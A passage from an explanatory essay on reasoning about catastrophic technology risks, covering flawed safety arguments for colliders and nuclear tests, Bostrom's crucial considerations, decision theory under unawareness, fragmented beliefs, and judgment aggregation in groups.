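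Their own history of the subject gives some reason to think it could be that low. An influential paper on an earlier American collider put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of around 30 steps. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The paper had treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, whatever the risk. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and got a risk below one in a trillion per year. As far as anyone can tell, the original conclusion was true even though the argument for it was flawed. One case proves little, but it illustrates that a bad argument for safety isn't evidence of danger, and that when the argument fails, the minister has to rely on whatever else she knows.

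How much she should worry then depends on whether anyone has described a way for the disaster to happen. Ord and colleagues rely on this in replying to the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a mechanism by which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems equally likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. Physicists had described mechanisms by which colliders could cause a disaster, though they thought these were very unlikely to work.

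A second argument can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose the minister gets another safety argument, also with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and still puts the risk at one in a thousand if both fail. The flaws then contribute only one in a billion to the total risk. But if one flaw in ten would affect both arguments, because both teams learned the same theory or used the same data, the contribution is about one in ten million, a hundred times larger. The 2008 safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used this strategy. The first argument was that black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, the Earth's survival would still be reassuring, because cosmic rays (fast particles from space) would make similar black holes in the atmosphere. Black holes from a collider could be dangerous while those from cosmic rays were harmless only if black holes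 could quickly shed their electric charge, which present physics suggests they couldn't. Even if they were stable and could shed their charge, the survival of dense stars would still rule out rapid destruction of the Earth.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of those authors later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. That may be a fair result of the calculation, but it is absurd as an overall credence. The chance of a flaw, multiplied by the risk given a flaw, would also have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody is that reliable at physics, or even at arithmetic.

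Ord and colleagues accept that their own paper may be wrong. But even if there is a 90% chance that people should take safety figures at face value, a risk estimate of one in a billion still rises to roughly one in ten million.

### Two calculations about bombs

The physicists who built the first nuclear weapons had to ask whether an explosion could make nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat the neighbouring air until the whole atmosphere burned. Three Manhattan Project scientists summarised the calculations in a 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The reaction could spread only if each newly heated region produced more energy than it lost. The main loss is radiation from hot electrons, and most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent.

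Where the three scientists didn't know a quantity, they deliberately chose a value that made ignition more likely. They assumed, for example, that colliding nitrogen nuclei would react about as readily as their size allowed. Even so, they found that energy losses would exceed energy gains at any temperature. The margin became uncomfortably thin at extreme temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to those temperatures. They still wanted more work done, because the argument was complicated and had no satisfactory experimental basis. Many far larger explosions have since taken place without igniting the atmosphere.

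The other calculation concerns Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, or 15 megatons. Ord and colleagues give the predicted yield as 4 to 8 megatons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives it as 6 to 7. Even compared with the highest of these figures, the actual yield was nearly double what the designers had predicted.

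The usual explanation is that the designers misunderstood the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. They supposedly treated lithium-7 as inert, but fast neutrons can split it and release tritium, an excellent fusion fuel. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives this account, and Ord and colleagues use it as their main example of a model that was too narrow.

This explanation is probably false. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, accept that knowledge of lithium-7 was poor. In July 1954, scientists at Los Alamos estimated that it produced tritium more than six times as readily as a paper published on the day of the test had suggested. But when Los Alamos ran the Bravo design through its modern computer codes, it found that lithium-7 had added little to the yield. Outsiders can't easily check calculations about bomb designs, but a colleague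 at Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, got similar results with different codes. Bates and Chadwick can only guess at the real cause, perhaps a poor description of how the bomb's materials behave under extreme conditions, and they think that nobody may ever fully understand it.

Ord and colleagues' example therefore contains an error, but the error doesn't weaken their argument much. A serious calculation by leading physicists did fail, and seventy years later nobody knows which part of it was wrong.

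It is less clear that the failed calculation caused the disaster. Fallout overexposed about 665 islanders on inhabited atolls and also irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, deny that the yield was to blame. Eleven days before the test, the designers sent its scientific leaders both a best estimate of the yield and an upper limit. The upper limit was high enough to include the actual 15 megatons, and the safety rules used upper limits. A 7-megaton test later in the same series produced a cloud almost as tall, so Bravo would have contaminated the atolls even if it had gone as planned. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a Pentagon agency, so neither was disinterested, but they cite the message that contained the limit.

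If they are right, the two calculations differed in their tolerance for error as well as in their outcome. The 1946 scientists only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, so they could be wrong about many details as long as each error exaggerated the danger. But an error in either direction spoils a best estimate of a bomb's yield. Bravo's upper limit did hold, but the prediction of where the fallout would go was wrong.

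*Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes a mistake behind that prediction. In 1952 the United States had exploded another very large bomb on a coral reef. Its fallout blew over open sea, and because nobody was measuring it there, many planners concluded that there had been very little. Better monitoring in 1952 could have corrected them, so this error counts against the quality of the decision to fire Bravo. It is harder to fault anyone for the unexplained error in the yield.

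Two cases are too few to estimate how often such arguments fail. The sample is also biased, because if the 1946 scientists had been wrong and a bomb had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to record the failure.

### Crucial considerations

Someone can get every figure right and still reach the wrong decision because she has left out an argument. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, compares her to a hiker who adjusts her course by compass and calculates how much water to carry, then notices that the compass magnet has come loose. This makes all her adjustments worthless, though none was a mistake in itself. Bostrom calls such a discovery a crucial consideration, meaning a fact or argument that would overturn a plan, rather than merely adjust it, if someone took it into account. For someone with a fixed standard of value, such as a utilitarian,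 it radically changes the expected value of some high-level aim.

Crucial considerations can come one after another and point in opposite directions. Bostrom calls such a sequence a deliberation ladder. His main example is whether to fund more research on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the molecular scale.

1. *Fund it.* Nanotechnology could greatly improve medicine and manufacturing, and provide clean energy.
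2. *Don't fund it.* It could also lead to new weapons of mass destruction, and so to an existential risk.
3. *Fund it.* If the technology is possible, someone will almost certainly develop it. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there instead.
4. *Don't add funding.* Responsible developers are already ahead, so more money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare for its dangers.
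5. *Push as hard as possible.* Hardly anyone is preparing, and nobody will do so seriously until a huge project is under way. A project that starts early begins from a lower level of technology and takes longer to finish, which leaves more time for preparation.
6. *Oppose extra funding.* Superintelligence or universal surveillance might remove the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology wouldn't remove theirs. Since humanity will have to face all these risks eventually, it is better to face nanotechnology last.
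7. *Don't oppose it.* Opponents would make enemies of the nanotechnologists and look anti-scientific to other researchers. A small group would achieve more by befriending the scientists and suggesting safeguards.

The verdict reverses at each of the six steps after the first. Bostrom took parts of the ladder from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, and sees no reason to think that the seventh step is the last. In his slides, he replaces nanotechnology with "X-Tech" because a similar ladder could apply to other technologies that are both useful and dangerous.

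The steps work in different ways. Step two adds a harm to be weighed. Step three makes that harm a reason *for* funding, because the more dangerous the weapons, the more it matters that responsible people get there first. Step five depends almost entirely on a claim about when people start to prepare, and anyone who doubts that claim is left with the conclusion of step four. By step seven, the question has changed from whether extra funding would be good to what a small group should say about it. Someone could accept both of the last two steps, wishing that the funding would end but not saying so.

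Bostrom gives several reasons why ladders are common for people who pursue very wide goals, such as the good of everyone who will ever live, and less common in private life. Billions of people have tried to have a healthy family and a decent career, and they have learned from the results. Evolution may also have given people desires that they can more or less satisfy in their surroundings. A utilitarian, by contrast, cares about distant galaxies and civilisations billions of years from now, which nobody has any experience with. She may also not fully understand her own goal. For example, it is unclear how to add up happiness in a universe that might be infinite.

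He also suggests that humanity may be near a turning point, close enough to see some of what will shape the future but too far away to see what to do about it. Another possible reason is that thinkers recently acquired powerful new concepts and haven't finished exploring with them. If that is the main reason, new crucial considerations should appear less often as the exploration nears its end, whereas lack of experience with the far future will be harder to overcome.

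This problem extends even to routine office work. A secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list so that colleagues don't have to type in each address. By ordinary standards this is a small improvement with no drawbacks. For someone trying to improve the whole future, its most important effect might be to speed up AI slightly, and Bostrom thinks it may well have made the world worse in expectation. The secretary can do her job well without a view about AI, and would need one only if she adopted this wider goal.

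### Do repeated flips mean bad reasoning?

Changing one's mind six times may be a normal result of learning when the arguments are evenly matched, even though it looks foolish. If the evidence leaves someone close to even odds, each new argument can easily change which view she thinks is more likely.

The size of the swings matters more than their number. Let *p* be someone's credence that extra funding would be good. If she revises it by the rules of probability, she can't expect it to move in a particular direction, since otherwise she should have moved it already. So the squares of all her later changes in credence will add up, on average, to no more than *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 if she starts at 1/2.

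Suppose step one takes her from 50% to 80%, and each later step throws her from 80% to 20% or back again. The total is

$$0.3^2 + 6 \times 0.6^2 = 2.25,$$

nine times the average that she should expect. A sound reasoner would move this much at most one time in nine. If she had moved only between 55% and 45%, the total would have been about 0.06, which is perfectly normal. So large, repeated swings suggest that she was too confident at each step. She treated the latest argument as decisive when she had good reason to expect another.

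This suggests overconfidence but doesn't prove it. Bostrom also chose his ladders because each step reverses the conclusion, so they can't show how often new considerations do this. Anyone can make a decision look like a ladder by alternating points for and against and treating each as stronger than everything before it. Someone who weighed all seven steps together might change her mind only once or twice.

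More fundamentally, the test assumes that she could have listed every possible argument at the start and given each a probability, but a crucial consideration is often one she had never thought of.

### Unawareness

Being unaware of a possibility is different from thinking it unlikely. Ord and colleagues describe how the nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the way heat flows through rock to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay because nobody yet knew of radioactivity, not because he thought it improbable. Taking more care over his existing probabilities would not have corrected the omission.

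Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, try to extend decision theory to people who are unaware of some relevant considerations. According to Elmitt's (2023) review of the book, *Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson. Beyond Uncertainty*, one of their cases is a policymaker deciding whether to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight when she hasn't thought of some of the possible consequences. Steele and Stefánsson start with the basic propositions she has thought of, which they call her awareness context. A possibility is a consistent way of assigning true or false to all of these propositions. If she has thought only of "the monsoon weakens" and "another country sprays too", she has four possibilities. If someone then suggests that the programme might stop suddenly, she has eight.

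Ordinary learning rules out possibilities instead of adding them. When she learns that the monsoon hasn't weakened, she crosses out two of the four possibilities and scales up her probabilities for the other two. The usual rule for revising probabilities covers only this kind of change, and not the addition of possibilities she hadn't considered.

### What a catch-all can do

The obvious remedy for an incomplete list of consequences is to add "something I haven't thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. The probabilities of the consequences a policymaker can name then add up to less than one, and the rest goes to the catch-all. She can give the catch-all a higher probability where she has more reason to expect surprises. It should presumably be higher for a new way of altering the stratosphere than for a new bridge.

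But a catch-all such as "something else" predicts nothing in particular, so it is hard to say how much any observation supports it, or how good or bad each option would be if it were true. A model of the monsoon, by contrast, gives some idea of what the rains will do, and observations can count against it. In Ord and colleagues' formula, P(X | ¬A) is so difficult to estimate because ¬A is a catch-all for all the ways an argument might fail.

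For a decision, what matters is whether the catch-all favours one option over another. Suppose that the policymaker gives 90% to the possibilities she can name, and that across these spraying is better than abstaining by 10 units on average. The remaining 10% goes to the catch-all. If she has no reason to think that unknown possibilities favour either option, the catch-all adds nothing to the difference, and she should spray. If she thinks that surprises would tend to be worse for a planet in the middle of a spraying programme, the catch-all favours abstaining, and it outweighs everything else once that average disadvantage exceeds 90 units:

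$$0.9 \times 10 = 0.1 \times 90.$$

According to Elmitt, Steele and Stefánsson argue that the policymaker can still maximise expected value if her list includes a catch-all and some basic conditions are met. That may be formally right, but in practice, whether she should spray can depend on a number for which she has very little evidence. If she has none, she may be clueless, with no adequate basis for judging which option is better overall.

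Many philosophers regard catch-alls as defective and conclude that the standard theory has to change. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson rejects that argument. On her view, someone whose awareness grows becomes able to distinguish possibilities they had lumped together. That may rescue the theory, but it doesn't help the policymaker value a group of possibilities that she can't yet tell apart.

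### Reverse Bayesianism

Suppose the new possibility has now occurred to her. How should she change her other credences? In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that they called reverse Bayesianism. She should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the things she had already considered. For any two old events E and F, with π₀ for her credences before and π₁ for those after, *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states the rule as

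$$\frac{\pi_1(E)}{\pi_1(F)} = \frac{\pi_0(E)}{\pi_0(F)}$$

Suppose an official gives 60% to normal rains under spraying, 30% to weak rains and 10% to no rains. A colleague points out that the rains might arrive two months late, and she gives this 20%. The rule reduces her earlier figures to 48%, 24% and 8%, so normal rains are still twice as likely as weak ones. She has to choose the 20% herself, because the rule doesn't determine how much credence a new possibility should get.

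Steele and Stefánsson deny that this is a general requirement of rationality. One of their objections, as Elmitt explains it, is that a new possibility can affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Kelvin's calculation is an example. Suppose he had thought an age of 20 to 40 million years a hundred times as likely as an age of over a billion, and someone had then suggested that the Earth might contain an unknown source of heat. That suggestion should have made the greater age seem less far-fetched, even before anyone found the source, but the rule would have kept the odds at a hundred to one.

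Their other, more radical objection is that thinking of a new question leaves no set of old beliefs unchanged for the rule to preserve. In their framework, a possibility consists of answers to every question the person has thought of, so a new question changes all the possibilities at once.

Defenders have repaired the rule in various ways. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some old possibilities as well as add new ones. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes that people first settle how their set of possibilities has changed, and only then extend their credences to it. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, holds that rationality constrains the response to a new possibility much less than the response to new evidence. If that is right, two officials with the same credences could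 learn of the same new danger and reasonably form very different credences, which would make their decisions harder to predict.

### Should unknown considerations shrink an estimate towards zero?

If crucial considerations keep turning up, it seems prudent to trust present estimates less. One tempting way is to shrink them and say that a policy that looks worth +50 today is perhaps worth +10, because something unknown will probably undermine the case for it.

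Whether this is right depends on how the unknown consideration would act. Suppose that it simply adds to or subtracts from the value of the policy, by 100 either way with equal chance. The policy will then turn out to be worth 150 or −50, and its expected value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 150 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-50) = 50.$$

The estimate is still +50, but the chance that the policy is good is now only one half. A person can therefore be entirely unsure whether a policy will help or harm and still be right to value it at +50. She also has more reason to wait, because if she could learn about the consideration first, she would go ahead only in the good case. That is worth ½ × 150 = 75 rather than 50, so the delay is worth up to 25 to her.

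Now suppose that the unknown consideration could reverse the value of the policy, as step three of the nanotechnology ladder turned a danger into a reason for funding. If it has a chance *r* of turning +50 into −50 and otherwise leaves the value alone, the expected value is 50(1 − 2*r*). Shrinking is correct in this case. At *r* = 0.3 the expected value is 20, and at *r* = 0.5 it is zero, so someone who thinks a reversal is as likely as not should give the policy no weight. The case for shrinking therefore depends on how often new considerations reverse old ones rather than add to them, which can't be estimated from a handful of ladders selected for their reversals.

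Shrinking also makes sense for first impressions, which tend to be too extreme. Suppose the true values of a large class of similar proposals average zero, and an analyst's errors are about as large as the real differences between the proposals. If she first values one at +50, the best estimate is about +25. The estimate should move towards the class average, though, which may not be zero. If similar proposals had turned out to be worth −60 on average, the best estimate would be about −5, and the correction would have reversed the decision. She should not shrink an estimate that already allows for such errors, because that would count the same doubt twice.

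Bostrom suggests that when a new argument seems to change the expected value of a policy, the true change is probably smaller than it appears. Applying this advice moves an estimate back towards the previous one, which is not necessarily towards zero. If a policy seemed to be worth +100 and a new argument seems to reduce its value to zero, someone who halves the change ends up at +50, whereas accepting the argument in full would have put her at zero.

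These cases fit the general principle that a person's present estimate should match the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. If she can predict that she will, on average, think less of a policy later, she should already think less of it now, but if she can't predict a direction, she has no reason to change her estimate. Steele and Stefánsson defend a similar rule for credences, which they call Awareness Reflection. In the talk summary *Higher seminar in the philosophy of science*, Stefánsson says that rationality puts few limits on how people respond to a new possibility but "surprisingly strict" ones on how they may expect to respond.

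Shrinking estimates works worst for very small risks of very large disasters. A one in a billion chance of killing 6.5 billion people means 6.5 expected deaths. Ord and colleagues allow for the possibility that the argument behind that estimate might be flawed, which raises the chance to one in a million and the expected deaths to about 6,500. A government that shrank the original figure towards zero because it expected surprises would have moved it in the wrong direction.

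## Fragmented worldviews, in one mind and in a group

The minister who signed the spraying permit decided badly because she never connected two facts she knew. A single, connected picture of the world could prevent such mistakes, but people who all share one picture can all be wrong without anyone noticing, so it isn't obvious how much connection is desirable.

### The case for integration

Aerts and colleagues compare the modern world to a house with so many new wings that its inhabitants get lost, while some concentrate on building a single room. They blame this fragmentation partly on specialisation, which leaves lay people unable to keep up with the sciences and scientists in neighbouring fields unable to keep up with each other. Aerts and colleagues think that most problems of the time, large and small, are related to this fragmentation, and that "without any form of integration, responsible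 action seems to be impossible."

Their better example is illness. A doctor looks for a physical cause, a psychologist looks for a link between body and mind, and a health service looks at absences from work and hospital bills, while the patient simply feels ill. They report that almost 60% of people who feel sick have complaints that no explicit physical illness explains. A health service that counts only diagnosed disease might refuse such a patient the treatment that would get her back to work, and then pay for her absence.

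Their other example is the conflict between rich and poor countries. Some people think that contact between societies enriches them, and others that it degrades them. Some think that prosperity produces culture, and others that culture produces prosperity. These views combine into four policies, ranging from economic protection with free cultural exchange to full cultural integration. The example shows that a practical question about trade or migration depends on much larger beliefs, but not that fragmented thinking causes the conflict, because each of the four positions is fairly coherent.

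The whole argument has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. *Knowledge is divided among people who don't understand each other's work.* Aerts and colleagues argue for this with examples, and few people would dispute it.
2. *Large problems cross these divisions.* The illness example supports this reasonably well.
3. *The divisions are a main reason the problems persist.* They only assert this. They don't compare fragmentation with other causes, such as conflicting interests, or look for problems that people solved without a shared picture. The United States and the Soviet Union had sharply opposed worldviews, yet they cooperated to eradicate smallpox.
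4. *A deliberately constructed global picture would lead to better action.* This is also an assertion. They describe the construction as work for decades, so they had no finished picture to test.

Bostrom (1997) argues in *Predictions from Philosophy* that an official who consults a dozen experts can't decide which of their contributions matter to her question without a sound grasp of the basic principles of every discipline involved. He therefore calls for polymaths, able people who would work full time on understanding science as a whole. He accepts that specialists will remain as necessary as ever, since an amateur can't advance theoretical physics.

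One of his examples is that proof of life having arisen independently on Mars could be bad news for humanity, which someone can see only by combining astronomy, evolutionary biology and engineering. A planetary scientist would welcome the discovery. But if life arose twice in one solar system, it is probably common on the ten billion or so habitable planets that Bostrom assumes the galaxy contains. Suppose also that simple life quite often evolves into something like humanity, that such a civilisation usually learns within a few centuries to build self-copying probes, and that some civilisations use them to spread across the galaxy. We should then have noticed them, and we haven't. So one of these suppositions would have to be false, and it might be that civilisations like ours rarely survive long enough to build the probes.

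Bostrom gives a real argument that someone needs to understand the basics of several fields, but he offers little evidence that a person who understands them will judge well. He was a philosopher himself, which may have influenced his view that philosophers' training is uniquely suited to the job.

### Fragmented belief in one person

The philosopher David Lewis described his own fragmented beliefs in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but he didn't notice because he never used them all at once. He concluded that his beliefs had been divided into consistent fragments that guided him in different situations.

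Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, develop this idea into a way of describing what a person will do. They start with the telephone directory. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized directories sorted by number instead of by name. These held the same information as ordinary ones, but a hacker could use them to find out quickly whose number he had. Human memory is similar. Jack can't name the person in apartment 23-H, but if someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she lives in 23-H. It is therefore not enough to say what Jack knows. We have to say what he can bring to mind in each situation, and Elga and Rayo do this with what they call an access table. One for the minister might look like this:

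| Situation | What she can bring to mind |
|---|---|
| An adviser asks what a sudden stop would do | Rapid warming |
| The treasury asks when the agency's money runs out | After ten years, unless parliament renews it |
| A company asks her to sign the permit | The benefits of cooling |

She needs the first two facts in the third situation. Her difficulty is like that of someone who knows the word "dreamt" but can't think of an English word ending in "mt".

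Sometimes a person has contradictory information in different situations. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of a police line-up, but who just as confidently helps an artist draw a fat, beardless one. She isn't uncertain, because an uncertain witness would hesitate. Calling her confused would be too vague, because that would also describe a witness who picked out beardless men and helped draw bearded ones.

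An official with beliefs like these is hard to predict unless you know which question she will be asked. She might approve a technology when asked how many patients it would save, refuse it when asked what would happen if it escaped from the laboratory, and feel no doubt either time. Whoever writes the question therefore has a good deal of power over her answer.

An access table describes such behaviour without explaining the mental mechanism behind it, a limit Elga and Rayo accept. They also warn that dividing the situations too finely turns the table into a list of everything the person does, which explains nothing.

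Some fragmentation may be useful. Andy Egan suggested in *Seeing and Believing* (2008) that people could hardly do without it, because their senses are fallible but produce beliefs immediately. Suppose a woman glimpses someone across the street and briefly believes it is a friend who died last year. If that belief immediately replaced every belief that conflicted with it, she would lose her memory of the funeral and could not correct the mistake. Fragmentation lets her keep the memory until she looks again.

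Connecting beliefs also takes effort. A minister who knows 1,000 facts has 499,500 pairs to compare, most of them pointless. Rayo and Elga, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, hold that rationality doesn't require ordinary people to see everything that follows from their beliefs, but often does require them to think in ways that make their minds more unified. They add that people can choose what to think about next by its expected value. By this standard, nobody could blame the minister for leaving most of her files unconnected. But she should have asked what might stop the program before she signed, because the danger of stopping it was an obvious reason to ask.

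### An agency that loses whatever happens

When offices of one agency disagree about a risk, the cost can be easy to calculate. Suppose the licensing office puts the chance of an accident at 2%. It sells a trader, for £3, a claim that pays £100 if the accident happens. The office expects to pay out £2 on average, so it thinks it has gained £1. The safety office puts the chance at 10%, so it values the claim at £10. It buys the claim from the trader for £9 and also thinks it has gained £1. The agency has lost £6 whether or not the accident happens, because any payout would go from one of its offices to the other.

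| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing office sells for £3 | −£97 | +£3 |
| Safety office buys for £9 | +£91 | −£9 |
| Agency as a whole | −£6 | −£6 |

The agency has lost £6 whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that a person whose credences break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, and the agency's loss is a small example. In Elga and Rayo's preferred version of their theory, someone with fragmented beliefs acts rationally if she maximises expected value using the credences that apply in her present situation. Both offices meet that standard, so choices that are each rational can still add up to a certain loss.

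Governments rarely trade with such people, but they can make the same mistake without placing a bet. An industry ministry might promise to cover £100 million of accident damage for a company in return for a £3 million fee. The treasury, which takes the danger more seriously, might then pay a private insurer £9 million for the same cover. The state would be £6 million poorer and carry the same risk as if it had done nothing.

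The agency could avoid the certain loss by using a single credence, even an absurd one. Suppose both offices agreed that the chance of an accident was 0.1%. They would then sell the £100 claim for 50p. If the evidence supported 10%, they would lose an average of £9.50 on each sale, more than the divided agency lost. So consistency protects the agency only against certain losses. It doesn't make the agency's beliefs more accurate, and the office with the higher estimate may have been the only one that understood the danger.

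### Three advisers and two answers

A group can also contradict itself when every member is consistent. Suppose three advisers agree that the government should hold a technology back if, and only if, it is dangerous and its safeguards will fail. They vote as follows:

| | The technology is dangerous | The safeguards will fail | Hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adviser B | Yes | No | No |
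| Adviser C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both reasons for holding the technology back and agrees that they are sufficient, but still votes to release it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts where several judges decide, for example, whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether he is liable.

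The panel's advice therefore depends on which questions it votes on. If the chair asks for votes on the two reasons and lets the recommendation follow from them, the panel will advise the government to hold the technology back. If he asks only for votes on the recommendation, it will advise release. No one can predict the result from the advisers' opinions alone, and a chair who knows those opinions can choose the procedure that gives him the answer he wants.

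In an even stranger example from List and Pettit, the workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and everyone could bear the loss. Each of the three workers rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But if they voted only on the conditions, each would pass by two votes to one, and the workers would commit themselves to a sacrifice that none of them wanted.

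If each of the three advisers is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views about danger and safeguards, the contradiction arises in six of the 64 possible sets of opinions, or about 9%. On very large panels the figure approaches 25%. Real advisers don't form opinions at random, and people who discuss a question often come to share views, so these figures show only that the contradiction isn't a rare fluke.

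The same thing can happen over time. List and Pettit describe a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September they must decide whether to cut other spending, and a majority may well oppose that. A parliament could similarly vote to begin spraying, later limit the agency's budget, and later still reject any plan to wind the spraying down.

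### Why a better voting rule doesn't solve the problem

List and Pettit prove that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider any rule that turns the members' judgments into judgments for the group, where the questions include at least two separate propositions, their conjunction ("both are true") and its denial ("not both"). They ask the rule to meet three conditions:

- *Universal domain*: it works for every combination of opinions that rational members might hold.
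- *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter who holds which opinion.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, in the same way for every proposition.

They also want the group's judgments to be as rational as those of its members. The group must take a position on every question (completeness), must not contradict itself (consistency), and must accept whatever follows from what it accepts (deductive closure). The theorem is that no rule can meet all these demands.

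The proof for three advisers is short. Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of supporters can matter, and that the same number must have the same effect for every proposition. In the table, "the technology is dangerous" and "the safeguards will fail" each have two supporters. So does "not both", since advisers B and C each deny one of the reasons. The panel must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "both", since it has rejected "not both". But then it must also accept that the technology is dangerous, which it has rejected.

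A group has to give something up to resolve contradictions in its views, and List and Pettit describe the drawback of each option. It can let a director settle the contradictions, but this makes its members less equal. It can derive its conclusion from the reasons it accepts, but its members may disagree about which claims are reasons and which are conclusions. For example, an adviser who is sure that the technology should go ahead may treat that as a reason to doubt that it is dangerous.

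The group can also require a very large majority before it accepts a claim. With three questions, more than two thirds of the members must agree, which on a panel of three means all of them. This rule prevents contradictions, but our advisers would then have nothing to report. When the panel reports nothing, a technology is in effect blocked if companies need permission to release it, and allowed if they don't.

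Discussion may help if it changes the pattern of disagreement, even if it doesn't produce agreement. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proves that majority voting is consistent when an odd number of members can line up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes stands on one side of everyone who says no. The person in the middle then always agrees with the majority, so the group's judgments are as consistent as hers. Our three advisers can't form such a line.

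List and Pettit deliberately leave credences aside, but probabilities offer another solution. Suppose that each adviser is 90% confident of what she accepts, gives 10% to what she rejects, and treats the two questions as independent. Adviser A then gives an 81% probability that the technology is dangerous and its safeguards are failing, while B and C each give 9%. On average, the panel gives 63% to danger, 63% to failing safeguards and 33% to both. These figures are consistent, since two things can each be likely without being likely together. They are also more useful than a vote, because a one in three chance of disaster may be enough reason to hold the technology back.

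The procedure still affects the result somewhat. If the chair multiplies the two averages instead of averaging the final figures, he gets 40% rather than 33%. But he can no longer turn a clear yes into a clear no by switching procedures.

### When disagreement makes a group more accurate

Averaging can improve accuracy as well as prevent contradictions. Suppose three people forecast that a technology will cause 2, 10 and 30 accidents in its first year, and the true number turns out to be 12. Their average is 14, which is closer to the true number than two of the three forecasts.

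The social scientist Scott Page calls the general result the diversity prediction theorem. Let θ be the truth, *sᵢ* the individual forecasts, *n* their number and *c* their average. Then

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-c)^2$$

The left side is the squared error of the group's forecast. The right side is the individuals' average squared error minus their diversity, which is how widely their forecasts are spread around their average. In the example, the individuals' squared errors are 100, 4 and 324, which average 142.67. The squared distances of their forecasts from the average forecast of 14 are 144, 16 and 256, which average 138.67. The difference is 4, which is the square of the group's error of 2.

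So the group's squared error can never be greater than the average of its members' squared errors, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. The theorem is only algebra and doesn't prove that a more diverse group is a better one, though it is sometimes taken that way. If the highest forecast had been 60 instead of 30, diversity would have risen from 138.67 to 658.67, but the average forecast would have moved to 24 and the group's squared error would have risen from 4 to 144. Extra diversity helps only if the members' average squared error rises by less than diversity does. In practice, this means finding people whose mistakes are different but no bigger.

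Disagreement can also keep a group from abandoning a good idea too early. Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) begins with the history of research on stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, but in 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria, and most researchers gave up the idea. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria do cause many ulcers. Zollman built a computer model of scientists who choose between two treatments and learn from their own results and those of their contacts. Communities with fewer connections took longer to settle on a treatment but chose the better one more often, because one unlucky result didn't reach everybody at once.

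A simpler example shows why. Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%, though nobody knows this yet. A team tries the new treatment on ten patients and gives up on it if no more than four recover. The team has a 17% chance of wrongly giving up. If four other teams hear of the failure and drop the treatment without trying it, the field loses the better treatment. If all five teams run their own trials before sharing results, the chance that they all give up is about one in 8,000.

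But the teams must eventually share their results. If the new treatment is worse and cures only 40% of patients, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the five teams will keep using it after its first trial. Zollman therefore wants diversity to be transient. He found that very stubborn scientists could also preserve diversity, but that stubbornness and poor communication together made it last too long.

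It is not clear how general his result is. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, found that poor communication helped only when the problem was hard, for example because the two treatments were almost equally good or the researchers had little data. Questions about new and powerful technologies are often hard in this sense. But the scientists in the model can keep experimenting after a mistake, so the result supports separate research teams much more than separate decisions to deploy a technology that nobody can withdraw.

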